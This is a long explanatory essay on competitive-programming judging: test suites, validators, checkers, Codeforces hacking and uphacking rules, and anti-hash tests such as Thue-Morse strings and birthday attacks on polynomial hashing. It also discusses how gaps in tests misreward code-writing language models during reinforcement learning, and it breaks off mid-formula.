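# Hacks and anti-heuristic tests in competitive programming, and their place in code rewards

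## Judges, test suites and wrong programs that pass

In competitive programming, contestants write short programs, against the clock, to solve precisely stated problems. They submit each program to an online judge, a server that runs it on a set of prepared inputs and reports whether every output was right. Codeforces is one of the largest competitive programming websites, and the International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC) is the main team event for university students. Neither requires a proof that a program is correct. A program that gives right answers on all the prepared inputs counts as a solution, even if some other legal input would break it. On Codeforces, contestants can earn points by finding such an input for a rival's program (a "hack"). Developers of language models now use the same problems, and the same way of marking them, to train models that write code, so a gap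 in the prepared inputs can affect what a model learns.

### From statement to verdict

The path of a submission is easiest to follow on a small problem, such as counting the different values in a list. The input gives a number n between 1 and 2,000, then n whole numbers, each between 0 and 10^18, and the program must print the count. For the numbers 7, 7 and 9, the answer is 2.

The ranges in the statement are the input constraints. Contestants may rely on them and don't have to check the input, according to *Guidelines for Producing a Programming Contest Problem Set* (Verhoeff, Furon and colleagues, 2026), the ICPC's manual for its judges. Each problem also has a time limit and a memory limit. Judges find the time limit by experiment. They write some solutions that ought to pass and others that ought to be too slow, run them all, and set the limit between the slowest good one and the fastest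 bad one. The manual warns that the unintended solutions sometimes perform surprisingly well. If a bad solution runs faster than a good one on the chosen tests, no time limit can reject the bad one and accept the good one, so the judges need different tests.

A problem's statement comes in a package of files, most of which contestants never see. Kattis' *Problem Package Format*, a standard for such packages, requires at least a configuration file, a statement, one secret test, a judge's solution that passes, and a program to check the inputs. Because the standard requires only one secret test, a complete package can still have a very poor test suite.

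The judge's solution, or reference solution, is the trusted program whose output defines the expected answer. The ICPC manual calls for several, written independently by different judges in at least two families of programming languages. A slow program that tries every possibility can also confirm the fast ones on small inputs. People who build training datasets usually don't have the jury's tests. In *HARDTESTGEN*, He, Choi and colleagues (2025) generated new inputs, ran up to eight human-written solutions per problem on them, and trusted the outputs if two of the solutions agreed on more than 90% of the inputs.

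The validator is the program that rejects illegal inputs. For the counting problem it would check that n lies between 1 and 2,000, that exactly n numbers follow, that each is in range, and that the spaces and line ends are where they should be. Codeforces requires a validator for every problem, and its documentation gives the reason: even experienced problem setters make mistakes, as they did at the ICPC World Finals of 2007. An illegal test mostly hurts correct programs. A correct program can crash or print nonsense on input that breaks the constraints, and the judge then rejects it. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *CodeContests+*, found this on a large scale in CodeContests, a training dataset from 2022 whose makers produced extra tests by altering existing ones. Of 1.18 million such tests, only 67.1% satisfied the constraints. (A language model wrote the validators behind that figure,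 and Wang and colleagues concede that some of them overlook a constraint, so the true share may be a little lower.)

The last part is the checker, the program that decides whether an output is acceptable. For the counting problem it only has to compare two numbers. But many problems have more than one right answer. If the task is to order n jobs so that each comes after the jobs it depends on, there can be as many as n! valid orders, and a plain comparison with the jury's order would reject all but one. He and colleagues found that 25.4% of the problems in their dataset needed a custom comparison. Zlobober's Codeforces guide to writing checkers explains that a checker usually reads the test input, the contestant's output and the jury's answer, and uses the input to determine whether the contestant's output is valid. The guide reserves a special outcome, "fail", for when a contestant's answer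 is better than the jury's, which means the reference solution is at fault and somebody has to investigate.

Once the package is ready, judging is mechanical. Under the default Codeforces contest rules, set out by the site's founder, MikeMirzayanov, a program passes a test if it ends normally (with return code 0), stays within the time and memory limits and prints a correct answer. It must pass every test to be accepted. Otherwise it receives a verdict that identifies the kind of failure.

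| Verdict | What happened | A program for the counting problem that would receive it |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted | It passed every test | Sorts the numbers and counts where the value changes |
| Wrong answer | It printed an incorrect output on some test | Prints n without looking for repeats |
| Time limit exceeded | It was still running at the limit | Loops forever when n is 1 |
| Memory limit exceeded | It asked for too much memory | Reserves one cell for every value up to 10^18 |
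| Runtime error | It crashed | Divides by n − 1, which is zero when n is 1 |

During a Codeforces contest, the judge runs only a small suite of tests, called pretests. After the contest, it runs the full suite, called system tests, and a program that passed all the pretests can still fail these.

### Counting a suite's mistakes

Verhoeff and colleagues advise judges to ask after each contest whether they had any false acceptances, which are wrong programs that pass every test. Measuring how prone a suite is to false acceptances requires programs whose correctness is already known. For example, someone could run 100 correct programs and 100 wrong ones on the same suite.

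| | Suite accepts | Suite rejects |
|---|---|---|
| 100 correct programs | 98 | 2 |
| 100 wrong programs | 15 | 85 |

The true positive rate is the share of correct programs that the suite accepts, here 98%. The true negative rate is the share of wrong programs that it rejects, here 85%. The 15 wrong programs in the "accepts" column are the false acceptances. Neither rate means much alone, because an empty suite has a true positive rate of 100% and a suite that rejects every program has a true negative rate of 100%. Suites that reject almost everything are fairly common in practice. Wang and colleagues found over 4,000 problems in CodeContests whose tests rejected at least 90% of the wrong programs and also at least 90% of the correct ones, which they attribute to illegal tests and missing checkers.

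Papers use "false positive" and "false negative" in opposite senses. He and colleagues and Wang and colleagues call a false acceptance a "false positive", since they treat "this program is correct" as the positive result. Hort and Moonen (2025), in *Codehacks*, a dataset of Codeforces hacks, call this a "false negative", since they treat tests as a way to detect bugs and the tests have missed one. Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *AutoCode*, follow the first convention and report error rates instead of success rates. On about 196,000 human submissions, half of them correct, they measured a false positive rate of 7.7% and a false negative rate of 46.3% for the CodeContests tests. In the table's terms, these are a true negative rate of 92.3% and a true positive rate of 53.7%.

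The two rates also leave out something that matters a great deal on hard problems, namely how many of the submitted programs are correct to begin with. In the table the suite accepts 113 programs, of which 98, or 87%, are correct. Now keep the suite as it is and give it 1,000 attempts at a problem so hard that only 10 are correct. It accepts about 10 correct programs and 15% of the 990 wrong ones, which is roughly 148. Only about 6% of the accepted programs are then correct. He and colleagues, who call this share precision, saw something similar with programs by Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, a small open model. Under the tests of TACO, an earlier training dataset, 96% of the accepted programs were correct on the easiest problems and 18% on the hardest. With their own tests the figures were 95% and 56%. (Some of the fall may come from weaker tests on the harder problems, and not just from the scarcity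 of correct programs.)

The labels used to evaluate a test suite can also be wrong. Wang and colleagues sampled up to 100 correct and 100 wrong submissions for each of 10,166 problems, 1.72 million in all, but "correct" here means that the original judge, which also had a finite suite, accepted the program. When a new suite rejects a supposedly correct program, either the new test is faulty or the old judge was wrong to accept the program. Wang and colleagues therefore take a low true positive rate, the share of supposedly correct programs that the new suite accepts, mainly as a sign of flawed tests. *CodeHacker* (2026), which describes a system for generating hacks, takes it as a sign that a new test has exposed wrong programs that the old judge accepted. Each interpretation fits its own case, since a third of the CodeContests tests were illegal, whereas a generated hack is an attempt to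 break a program that the old suite passed. A strong suite can therefore have a low true positive rate, and telling it apart from a flawed one requires checking that the inputs are legal and the expected answers are right.

### Random tests and targeted tests

One wrong program for the counting problem reads all the numbers correctly but records them in a table with 32-bit keys, although values up to 10^18 need 64 bits. A 32-bit key keeps only a number's remainder on division by 2^32, or 4,294,967,296, so 0 and 4,294,967,296 get the same key. Given just those two numbers, the program prints 1, but the right answer is 2.

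That input is a targeted test, built to break a particular program or a known wrong approach. A random test comes from a generator whose author had no particular wrong program in mind. Suppose the generator draws 2,000 numbers, the most that the statement allows, evenly from the whole legal range. They form 1,999,000 pairs, and each pair shares a 32-bit key with a probability of about 1 in 4.29 billion, so the program fails roughly one such test in 2,150. It would most likely pass a suite of a hundred random tests. If the generator draws only numbers below 4,294,967,296, no number of random tests will expose the bug.

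Whether a random test catches a bug depends on the bug, the constraints and the generator. If the problem statement had allowed 200,000 numbers, a single random test of full size would have contained about 4.7 clashing pairs on average and exposed the same bug about 99% of the time.

The same contrast shows up with programs that are correct but slow. He and colleagues give the example of adding up the distances from every node to the root of a tree, a network in which every node except the root has one parent and each link has a length. A naive program walks from each node up to the root, which takes at most about n × d steps for n nodes and a tree of depth d. If a generator picks each new node's parent at random from the earlier nodes, the depth grows only like the logarithm of n. With 100,000 nodes, the naive program then needs a few million steps at most, well within an ordinary time limit.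 If the tree is a single chain, the program needs about 5 billion steps. A chain is a valid input, and a setter who has thought about the naive program will include one in the suite, but the random generator will almost never produce one.

### The suite as a reward

In reinforcement learning, each of a model's attempts receives a number called the reward, and training makes attempts with higher rewards more likely. For code, a script can compute a test-based reward by running the model's program on the test suite, as a judge does. He and colleagues give 1 to a program that passes every test and 0 to any other, while Wang and colleagues give +1 and −1. In both cases, the model writes several programs for the same problem and training compares them. Wang and colleagues write the comparison as A = (R − mean) / std, where R is one program's reward and the mean and standard deviation are taken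 over the group's rewards. Training makes a program with a positive A more likely and one with a negative A less likely.

Suppose a model makes eight attempts at the counting problem, all of them wrong, but the one with the 32-bit key passes the suite. Its A is about +2.65, while the other seven get about −0.38 each (whether failure scores 0 or −1 makes no difference). Training pushes the model towards the 32-bit key, though it has not yet solved the problem once. If the suite had contained the two-number test above, all eight would have received the same reward and the model would not have been pushed in any direction. The error is likely to persist, because the next program with the same bug will be run against the same suite and will most likely get the same reward. Zhou and colleagues describe faulty tests of this sort as misspecified rewards, which can lead a model to optimise for the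 wrong thing. It is less clear how much harm a given false acceptance does. The program with the 32-bit key uses the right method and has only one wrong declaration, so a model might well learn something useful from it. Giving full reward to a naive tree program, however, reinforces the method that the problem was meant to rule out.

This raises the questions of which wrong programs targeted tests catch that a large number of random tests would miss, and whether the datasets behind test-based rewards contain targeted tests at all. The datasets may lack them even for problems whose original suites were excellent. As Wang and colleagues point out, most contest platforms do not release their tests, so dataset builders have largely had to make their own.

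## How a hack is made and when it becomes a permanent test

The program with the 32-bit key would probably pass a hundred random tests, but somebody reading its source code could spot the mistake in a minute. Codeforces awards points for hacks, which gives contestants a reason to read each other's code.

### A hack during a round

Before an ordinary round, Codeforces randomly splits the contestants into rooms of about 40. Suppose Anna and Boris share a room, both have passed the pretests for the counting problem, and Boris wrote the program with the 32-bit key. Under MikeMirzayanov's default rules, Anna must lock the problem before she can hack anyone. Once she does, she can read what the others in her room submitted for that problem, but she can never resubmit her own solution, even if she finds a bug in it.

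The site shows her their code as a picture. qwexd, who wrote a user guide to hacking, explains that this stops her from copying the code and testing it on many inputs. Using text-recognition software counts as cheating, but she may retype Boris's program and run it on her own computer.

Anna notices the 32-bit keys and types in a test with n = 2 and the numbers 0 and 4,294,967,296. If she needed 2,000 numbers, she could instead submit a generator, a short program that prints the test. Codeforces' preliminary rules require a generator to print the same test every time, so it can't take its random numbers from the clock.

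The validator then checks her input. If her input had declared three numbers but contained only two, the site would report it as invalid and ignore the attempt. The site also ignores an attempt if the generator crashes, if Boris has resubmitted in the meantime, or if somebody else has just broken the same program.

Anna's input is legal, so the judge runs the reference solution and Boris's program on it. The reference solution prints 2 and Boris's program prints 1, so the hack succeeds and Anna gains 100 points. It would also have succeeded if his program had crashed or run past the time limit. If his program had printed 2, she would have lost 50 points. A hack therefore gains points on average when its chance of success is above one in three, ignoring the time Anna could have spent on another problem.

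Boris's score for the problem drops to zero. Unless he has also locked the problem, he can fix his program and resubmit it. The judge will then run the new version on the pretests and on Anna's input, which he can't see.

An unsuccessful hack is weak evidence that a program is correct. One user commented below the preliminary rules that they had tried to hack a program that used uninitialized variables. Such a program may print the right answer on one run or with one compiler and a wrong one on another, and this program survived the hack.

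A successful hack can also be mistaken, if the validator accepts an illegal input. This seems to have happened in Round 891 (Div. 3), where contestants hacked solutions to one problem with inputs containing a zero, which the statement didn't allow. According to a comment on I_am_Polish_Girl's blog, the organisers removed those tests, cancelled the hacks and rejudged the submissions.

TopCoder, an older contest site, had a "challenge phase", separate from coding time, in which contestants tried to break each other's programs. Codeforces put both activities into the same two hours, and some early commenters on its rules disliked having to choose between them. The rules' author avoided the word "challenge" because it translates badly into Russian and TopCoder might want it for itself.

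### Hacking after a round

Codeforces sorts its rounds by contestants' strength, from Div. 1 for the strongest to Div. 4, which affects the ratings only of people below 1400. Its Educational rounds affect the ratings of people below 2100. Instead of rooms, Educational, Div. 3 and Div. 4 rounds have an open hacking phase, which lasts 12 hours after the contest and lets anyone read any submission. awoo (2025), announcing an Educational round, told contestants that they could copy any solution and test it locally, which the ordinary rules forbid. Hackers don't need to have solved the problem, and they neither win nor lose points. When the phase ends, the judge is supposed to rerun every accepted program on a test suite that includes the hacks.

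Participants can make many hacks even when no points are at stake. *Educational Codeforces Round 25* (awoo, 2017) reports 929 successful hacks and 587 unsuccessful ones in one round. The five most active hackers made 461 of the successful ones, about half, and one of them, halyavin, made 219. A collection of hacks from such a round can therefore largely reflect what a few people chose to look for.

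An uphack is a hack made after the contest has ended, and its input can be added to the problem's permanent tests. Before this, users asked for missing tests in the comments, and problem setters or coordinators added them by hand. MikeMirzayanov announced that Div. 1 participants could hack any solution for a week after almost any contest, and that the system would automatically add each successful input to the problem. He forbade hacking programs that contain an intentional mistake, and said he didn't open uphacking to everyone because of the risk of bad behaviour. In 2024, users answering a question on lOthBroK286's blog said uphacking required the rank of Candidate Master or higher.

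| | Hack in a room | Open hacking phase | Uphack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rounds | Div. 1, Div. 2 and mixed | Educational, Div. 3, Div. 4 | Almost any, as announced |
| Time | During the round | 12 hours after it | One week after it |
| Who may hack | People in the same room who have locked the problem | Anyone | Div. 1 participants |
| Points | +100 or −50 | None | None |
| Effect on a broken program | Loses its points at once | Fails in the final standings | Contest verdict stays; a practice program's verdict becomes "hacked" |

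An uphack doesn't change contest verdicts, so a program can count as accepted in the standings and still fail the current test suite. One user who commented on the announcement had resubmitted a program that passed during a contest and received "wrong answer". In a dataset built from Codeforces verdicts, an old "accepted" may therefore reflect a weaker suite than the site now uses.

### From hack to permanent test

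Anna's input has broken Boris's program, and other contestants may have made the same mistake. The default rules only provide for adding her input to the pretests for Boris. It affects other contestants only if the organisers add it to the system tests, and they can miss a step, as happened in August 2025. In *Hack tests not added for system testing*, djm03178 (2025) reported that six hacks from a round were missing when the judge ran the system tests, and estimated that at least a few hundred more programs would fail if they were included. An organiser replied that they had clicked the "add hacks" button but had started system testing without first rebuilding the problem's package. They apologised and corrected the tests, with ratings to follow.

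Some hacks seem to be left out of the system tests deliberately. In January 2025, djm03178 described a combined Div. 1 and Div. 2 round in which contestants had made many hacks on problem B. djm03178 had made four different hacks, each with 1,000 small cases, and found only one of them in the system tests, as test 18. About 30 people seemed to have made distinct hacks, but the problem had only 10 pretests and 23 main tests. If the 23 included the pretests, at most 13 of them could have come from hacks.

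Most of the programs that failed system testing failed on test 11. About 300 others passed that test and then failed on djm03178's hack, so a single hack can affect hundreds of results. djm03178 could not tell how many programs that passed every test would have failed on the missing inputs.

djm03178 knew of no rule that every successful hack must become a system test, and could think of only one reason to leave any out, which is that each extra test slows down system testing. There is a way round this for problems whose inputs hold many separate cases. In an earlier round, the organisers had packed many hacks into one test. djm03178 proposed doing the same with all the hacks that cause wrong answers. (Hacks that cause time-outs are harder to combine, since each may need the whole input to itself.)

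Other users have reported similar gaps. ShirayukiNoa (2025), in *Codeforces Round 996's System Test has something wrong*, pointed to a program that passed the system tests even though a successful hack from the same round would break it. A commenter on MikeMirzayanov's announcement of uphacking reported that in Round 855 (Div. 3), the tests for later submissions included uphacks but not successful hacks from the open phase. The same user found that in Round 859 (Div. 4) the tests didn't include uphacks either, and didn't know why.

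In *Test cases for problem D in the last contest*, 21.0 (2024) describes resubmitting code after an Educational round in December 2024. Somebody had hacked the code in the open phase, but the judge accepted it. This case is less clear than the others because the problem required contestants to choose how many iterations to run within the time limit, and a program close to the limit might fail on one run and pass on the next.

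These are individual complaints, so they can't be used to estimate what share of hacks is missing from test suites. But they show that an input that hacked a program isn't always in the problem's suite, so a dataset builder has to check that it is.

### Problems with hacking switched off

Since late 2025, contestants have been unable to hack many problems. In October, hxu10 announced that Round 1061, a Div. 2 round, would try a new system with hacks disabled for the earlier problems, in this case A to D. According to its announcement, Round 1063 in November would disable hacks on A, B and C and use the same tests for these problems in the pretests and system tests. Neither announcement gives a reason.

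Uphacking was also turned off, according to namespace_std, who complained around the end of the year that most Div. 2 problems from A to D now allowed neither kind of hack. The complaint's example is the same kind of mistake as Boris's, a table with 32-bit keys. namespace_std noticed it right after submitting, but the program passed every test. If uphacking had been on, somebody could have added an input to catch it. With both kinds of hack off, only the setters can change the permanent suite.

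There are two plausible motives. One is cheating. A contestant can lock a problem, read a good solution in the room and pass it to friends while the round is still running. ace5 received a warning about copied code and traced the leak to the only other person in the room who had locked the problem. An organiser confirmed that such leaks happen sometimes and took away that person's rating for the round. (A similar accusation by fbrunodr (2024), in *[People abusing hacking to cheat]*, fell apart when others pointed out that the suspect had never locked the problem.)

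The other motive is that hacking during a round had come to look unfair. In *Hacking (as a CF feature) does not fit modern competitive programming*, Um_nik (2024) argued that it rewarded luck in room assignment and asked for its removal. Someone replied in the thread that changes were on the way. Disabling hacks on easy problems would address both complaints, but neither explains why uphacking, which happens after the contest, was removed too. namespace_std mentions that restoring uphacks might need some development work, which suggests a technical cause.

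In March 2026, pilliamw complained in *Codeforces needs a Better Rules Page* that the Codeforces rules were spread over five blog posts and that the meaning of terms such as "open hacking phase" was hard to find on the site. The old default rules still apply unless a round's announcement changes them, so finding out whether a problem could have received hacks requires looking up its round.

### Which programs attract hacks

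Even when hacking is enabled, hacks are an unrepresentative sample of the mistakes in accepted programs. Hard problems get few hacks because two people in the same room, the hacker and the target, must both have solved the problem. Suppose half of all contestants solve the easiest problem. In a room of 40, a hacker will have about 19 programs to read. If one contestant in 50 solves the hardest problem, only about one room in five will have at least two solvers. Disabling hacks on problems A to D therefore removes them from the problems where they were most common.

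Strong pretests also leave little to hack. While preparing a Div. 2 round, Um_nik learned from a coordinator that pretests should be the same as system tests on every problem, and concluded that deliberately weak pretests no longer existed. So a problem may have no hacks because its test suite is excellent, because it was too hard for anyone to attack, or because the organisers switched hacking off.

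Many hacks on one problem may all exploit the same gap in its tests. Um_nik had the impression, based on "exactly zero research", that 99% of hacks during rounds came from the rare occasions when the setters had missed a popular wrong solution. Each room might then contain about 15 programs with the same bug, worth 1,500 points in total to whoever hacked them first. A regular hacker replied that most of their own hacks were instead against chaotic, improvised code or programs that were obviously too slow. They explained that an easy Div. 2 problem might have only four to six pretests, with perhaps just one of full size. Both may be right, since a few rounds with a popular bug can produce more hacks than all the other rounds combined.

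In a room, a failed attempt loses the hacker 50 points and time is short, so it makes sense to attack mistakes that are easy to recognise. A commenter on qwexd's guide recommends looking for programs that take square roots with the ordinary floating-point function, and trying numbers of the form x² or x² − 1. For example, the square root of 10^18 − 1 is slightly below 10^9, so its whole part is 999,999,999. But standard 64-bit floating point rounds 10^18 − 1 to 10^18, so the function returns exactly 10^9 and the program is off by one.

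In the open phase, a failed attempt carries no penalty and the code is available as text, so a hacker can try one input against hundreds of programs. In *Automated hacking in prolonged hacking phase*, adamant (2024) noticed that djm03178 had made 51 successful and 23 unsuccessful hacks in Round 952, the last four of them within a minute. adamant suspected a tool that searched for programs using C++'s standard hash tables and sent the same kind of anti-hash test to each. Another user in Um_nik's thread claimed that 90% of the hacks in any Div. 3 or Educational round were of this kind. That is also an impression, but it fits the incentives, because a hacker can reuse a test prepared for a flaw in a widely used library but has to study each person's faulty argument separately.

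Hackers also choose their targets by who wrote the program. qwexd advises sorting submissions by running time to find slow ones, and looking at people rated below 1500, who make more mistakes (qwexd admits that this may be "a little unethical"). A contestant who wants a better place also has a reason to target those ranked just above. Hackers are less likely to notice a mistake in a middling program by a middling contestant, so a program may go unhacked because nobody read it.

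Some hacks reveal nothing about honest mistakes. Hort and Moonen value hacks as edge cases that would take a lot of work to create by hand, but a few users have created both the edge case and the program that fails on it. Zaoly (2023), in *What if “landmine codes” occur in hackable Codeforces contests?*, found such a program in a Div. 4 round. The task was to count the positions in which a ten-letter string differs from "codeforces". The program did this correctly for every string except "xxxxxxxxxx", for which it printed −1 and stopped, and the hack used that string. Zaoly saw at least three such cases in the same round and suspected people of using second accounts to collect 100 points, although hacks in Div. 4 rounds earn none.

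Practice seems a more likely motive. demitronization found similar programs in an Educational round, some of them identical but submitted by different people, and a commenter suggested that users were teaching themselves how hacking works. The inputs that break these programs are legal, so a validator won't reject them. MikeMirzayanov's ban on attacking such programs was meant to keep these inputs out of the permanent tests, but it works only if uphackers obey it. Someone collecting hacks for a dataset would have to read the target program to notice that its author had made the error on purpose.

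## Strings built to make polynomial hashes collide

Polynomial hashing is a fast way to compare strings. Contestants copy the same few lines of code for it from one program to the next, often with the same constants, so hackers can target many programs at once.

### Comparing strings through a single number

Suppose a problem gives a string of 100,000 letters and asks 100,000 questions, each about whether two pieces of the string are equal. Comparing two pieces letter by letter takes time proportional to their length, according to *Hashing Techniques*, training notes from the Hong Kong Olympiad in Informatics. If each piece has 50,000 letters, the program may need 5 billion steps. Contestants therefore turn each piece into a number, called its hash, and compare the hashes.

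For a polynomial hash, the program first gives every letter a numerical code. The hash of a string with codes s_0, s_1, …, s_(n−1) is then

H(s) = s_0 + s_1·P + s_2·P^2 + … + s_(n−1)·P^(n−1), modulo M.

P is the base and M is the modulus. "Modulo M" means the program keeps only the remainder after dividing by M. With A = 0, B = 1 and P = 3, ABBA gives 3 + 9 = 12 and BAAB gives 1 + 27 = 28 before the program takes the remainder.

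The program computes the hash of every prefix once, adding one term at a time. It then subtracts the hash of the first l letters from the hash of the first r to get the hash of the substring between them, multiplied by P^l. Substrings that start at different places are multiplied by different powers of P, so the program multiplies each result by the other's power before comparing them. Each comparison takes a few multiplications, however long the substrings are.

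Equal strings always have equal hashes, but two different strings can also have the same hash. This is called a collision, and it makes the program treat the strings as equal. Collisions are unavoidable because there are more possible strings than hashes. Even M = 2^64 allows only about 1.8 × 10^19 hashes, which is fewer than the number of strings of 14 capital letters.

Many contestants have chosen M = 2^64 because a 64-bit unsigned integer takes this remainder automatically when it overflows, much as the 32-bit keys did in the counting problem. This works extremely well on random strings. In *Analysis of polynomial hashing*, purplesyringa (2022) calculated that if letters could take any value from 0 to M − 1, two random strings would collide with probability 1/M, whatever the base and modulus. A bad choice of P or M therefore causes extra collisions only on strings with some structure.

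tril0713 had a program of this kind and asked on Codeforces whether anyone could hack it, since 15,000 stress tests (automated comparisons with a program believed to be right) had found nothing wrong. If those inputs were random, that result was to be expected. Even if every test had compared a hundred million pairs of strings, the chance of a single collision in all 15,000 would have been about one in 12 million. Someone replied with a generator a few lines long, which printed a string of 5,000 zeros and ones and broke the program at once.

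### The Thue-Morse string

The generator printed the start of the Thue-Morse sequence. The sequence begins with A and grows by repeatedly appending a copy of itself with every A and B swapped, giving A, AB, ABBA, ABBABAAB and so on.

Let S_k be the string after k doublings and T_k its complement, so that both have 2^k letters. S_(k+1) is S_k followed by T_k, and T_(k+1) is T_k followed by S_k. The half that comes later starts at position 2^k, so its hash gets the extra factor P^(2^k):

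H(S_(k+1)) = H(S_k) + P^(2^k)·H(T_k)

H(T_(k+1)) = H(T_k) + P^(2^k)·H(S_k)

Subtracting the lower line from the upper one gives

H(S_(k+1)) − H(T_(k+1)) = (1 − P^(2^k)) · (H(S_k) − H(T_k)).

Each doubling multiplies the difference by one more factor. At the start the strings are A and B, whose codes differ by 1. After Q doublings the difference is therefore, up to its sign,

(P − 1)(P^2 − 1)(P^4 − 1) … (P^(2^(Q−1)) − 1).

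For P = 3 and two doublings, this is 2 × 8 = 16, which is the gap between 12 and 28 above. ABBA and BAAB therefore collide modulo 16, where both have the hash 12. (Real programs use codes such as 65 and 66 for A and B. This changes both hashes by the same amount, so the collision remains.)

For the strings to collide modulo 2^64, the product must be divisible by 2^64. If P is odd, P − 1 has at least one factor of two. P^2 − 1 equals (P − 1)(P + 1), a product of two consecutive even numbers, one of which is divisible by 4, so it has at least three factors of two. Each later term is the previous term multiplied by an even number, as in P^4 − 1 = (P^2 − 1)(P^2 + 1), so it has at least one more factor of two.

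| Term | Its value for P = 3 | Factors of two, at least, for any odd P | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| P − 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| P^2 − 1 | 8 | 3 | 4 |
| P^4 − 1 | 80 | 4 | 8 |
| P^8 − 1 | 6,560 | 5 | 13 |
| P^16 − 1 | 43,046,720 | 6 | 19 |

By the tenth term, P^512 − 1, the guaranteed total is 1 + 3 + 4 + … + 11 = 64. S_10 and T_10, with 2^10 = 1,024 letters each, therefore collide modulo 2^64 for every odd base. After nine terms the guaranteed total is only 53, and P = 3 gives exactly 53, so the 512-letter strings S_9 and T_9 do not collide for that base. A problem that takes a single string needs S_11, whose two halves are S_10 and T_10.

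Zlobober, who published the attack on Codeforces in about 2012, proved a slightly looser bound, that Q = 12 is enough, by counting one factor of two for the first term, two for the next and so on. dacin21 (2018) pointed out in *On the mathematics behind rolling hashes and anti-hash tests* that P^2 − 1 is always divisible by 8, which brings the length down to 2^10.

Even bases fail for a simpler reason. If P is even, P^64 is divisible by 2^64, so the program multiplies every letter after the first 64 by zero. Any two strings that agree on their first 64 letters then have the same hash. A Thue-Morse string also causes this collision, because S_9 contains S_6 followed by T_6 and S_6 followed by S_6. One string of 2,048 letters therefore produces a collision for any base.

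According to Zlobober, the test first appeared in 2003, in a problem called "cubes" at a school programming contest in St. Petersburg. The problem later went into a training collection, where many generations of students, including Zlobober, submitted hash solutions and got "wrong answer" on test 27. Nobody could explain why changing the base didn't help. A commenter on the post added that a group involved in the 19th Polish Olympiad in Informatics had come across the same case by accident.

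Zlobober demonstrated the attack on an old solution by Petr Mitrichev, one of the winners of Codeforces Beta Round 7. The problem asks for the sum of the "palindrome degrees" of all prefixes of a string. A palindrome's degree is one more than that of its first half, and any other string has degree 0. In S_11, only the prefixes of 1, 4, 16, 64, 256 and 1,024 letters are palindromes, each of degree 1, so the answer is 6. Petr's program printed 8. The collision would explain the extra 2, because S_11 read backwards is T_11, which has the same hash, so the program would take the whole string for a palindrome. The first 1,024 letters, which are half of the string, have degree 1, so the program would give the whole string degree 2. On a string of 2^20 letters, the program printed 2,055 instead of 11.

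Some contestants tried to keep the automatic remainder from integer overflow and change the rest of the hash. In the comments on Zlobober's post, somebody proposed replacing the base with a 2 × 2 matrix containing an odd number b and invited others to break it, which somebody did about two years later. When every entry is reduced modulo 2, the cube of such a matrix is the identity matrix, so the cube behaves like an odd number in the proof. Putting the Thue-Morse letters at every third position and filling the gaps with A is therefore enough to cause a collision, and takes 3 × 2^11 = 6,144 letters. Larger matrices require longer strings to break, but they make the hash slower.

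### Known bases and prime moduli

The usual remedy is a prime modulus such as 10^9 + 7. The Thue-Morse proof then fails because its terms no longer accumulate factors of the modulus. With P = 2 and M = 7, for example, the powers 2, 4, 16, 256 and so on leave remainders that alternate between 2 and 4, so the terms in the product leave remainders that alternate between 1 and 3. Since 7 is prime and none of these remainders is zero, the product is never zero modulo 7.

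No other short string works for every base either. The difference between the hashes of two distinct strings of length n is a polynomial in P of degree at most n − 1. Modulo a prime, such a polynomial has at most n − 1 roots unless all its coefficients are zero, so the pair collides for at most n − 1 bases. As purplesyringa concludes, strings that collide for every base must have a length close to the modulus, which here means about a billion letters.

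Some pairs of different strings have the same polynomial hash modulo a prime p for every base P that p doesn't divide. *The White-Box Adversarial Data Stream Model* (2022) derives one such pair from Fermat's little theorem, by which P^(p−1) leaves the remainder 1 modulo p. If a string has a single B and every other letter is A, with A counted as 0, moving the B by p − 1 places leaves the hash unchanged. When p is about a billion, the strings need about a billion letters, which no contest allows.

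A hacker can avoid this limit by reading the base in the target program and attacking only that one. If the modulus M is near 10^9, trying random strings is enough to find a collision, because of the birthday paradox. Among k random strings there are about k²/2 pairs, and each pair collides with probability about 1/M, so the chance of at least one collision is about 1 − e^(−k²/(2M)). It reaches one half at k ≈ 1.18 × √M, or about 37,000 strings. An ordinary computer hashes that many in well under a second, and if none collide, the hacker draws more.

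For the modulus 10^9 + 7, dacin21 found that colliding strings of about six letters were enough in practice, though the exact length depends on the base. With the common base P = 31, the hashes of any two different strings of six lowercase letters differ by less than 10^9 before reduction modulo 10^9 + 7, so they can't collide, and the hacker needs at least seven letters.

Many contestants therefore use double hashing, in which the program computes two hashes of each string with different moduli and treats two strings as equal only if both hashes match. Two primes near 10^9 give about 10^18 possible pairs of hashes. A direct birthday attack would need roughly a billion strings, and dacin21 estimated that it would take more than 9.5 GB of memory.

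Breaking one hash at a time takes far less computation. The hacker first finds two short strings of equal length, X and Y, that collide under one of the hashes. The hash of a longer string depends only on the hashes and lengths of its parts, so if each block is either X or Y, all strings with the same number of blocks collide under this hash. The hacker then runs another birthday attack against the remaining hash, using X and Y as the letters. Thirty blocks allow about a billion strings, more than enough for a collision. If X and Y have six letters each, the colliding strings have 180 letters each. dacin21 credits this method to ifsmirnov, who used it in a library for generating tests.

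The same trick defeats a program that combines a prime modulus with 2^64, if the hacker knows the base for the prime. The hacker picks blocks X and Y that have the same hash modulo the prime, then arranges them in Thue-Morse order so that the full strings also collide modulo 2^64. One commenter thought this would need 2^27 letters, or about 134 million. dacin21 replied that the commenter had confused the number of strings to try with their length. Two strings, each with 2^10 blocks of six letters, total 12,288 letters.

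Around 2015, adamant claimed that a modified Thue-Morse string could break even double hashing. These results show that it can if one modulus is 2^64 and the hacker knows the base for the other, but that it can't defeat every program with two prime moduli. For two primes near 10^9, two different strings of 100,000 letters collide for fewer than 100,000 bases under each prime. At most about one combination of bases in 100 million therefore makes them collide under both, however the letters are arranged.

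A long test can contain many such pairs, which makes the limit weaker but doesn't remove it. If the program makes 100,000 comparisons, at most about one combination of bases in 1,000 can fail. If it sorts the hashes of 100,000 substrings to look for repeats, it effectively compares 5 billion pairs, and the limits for all of them add up to too much to give a useful bound. But the ordinary Thue-Morse string is very poorly suited to such a test. Modulo 10^9 + 7, S_k and T_k collide only for the bases 1 and −1, however many doublings the hacker makes. Modulo 998,244,353, another popular prime, S_17 and T_17 have 131,072 letters each and collide for 65,536 bases, or about 0.007% of all possible bases.

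### Attacks on larger moduli

Some programs use a single prime near 10^18, for which a birthday attack again needs about a billion strings. Faster attacks look directly at the differences between letters. If d_j is the difference between the codes at position j, two strings of equal length collide when

d_0 + d_1·P + d_2·P^2 + … + d_(n−1)·P^(n−1)

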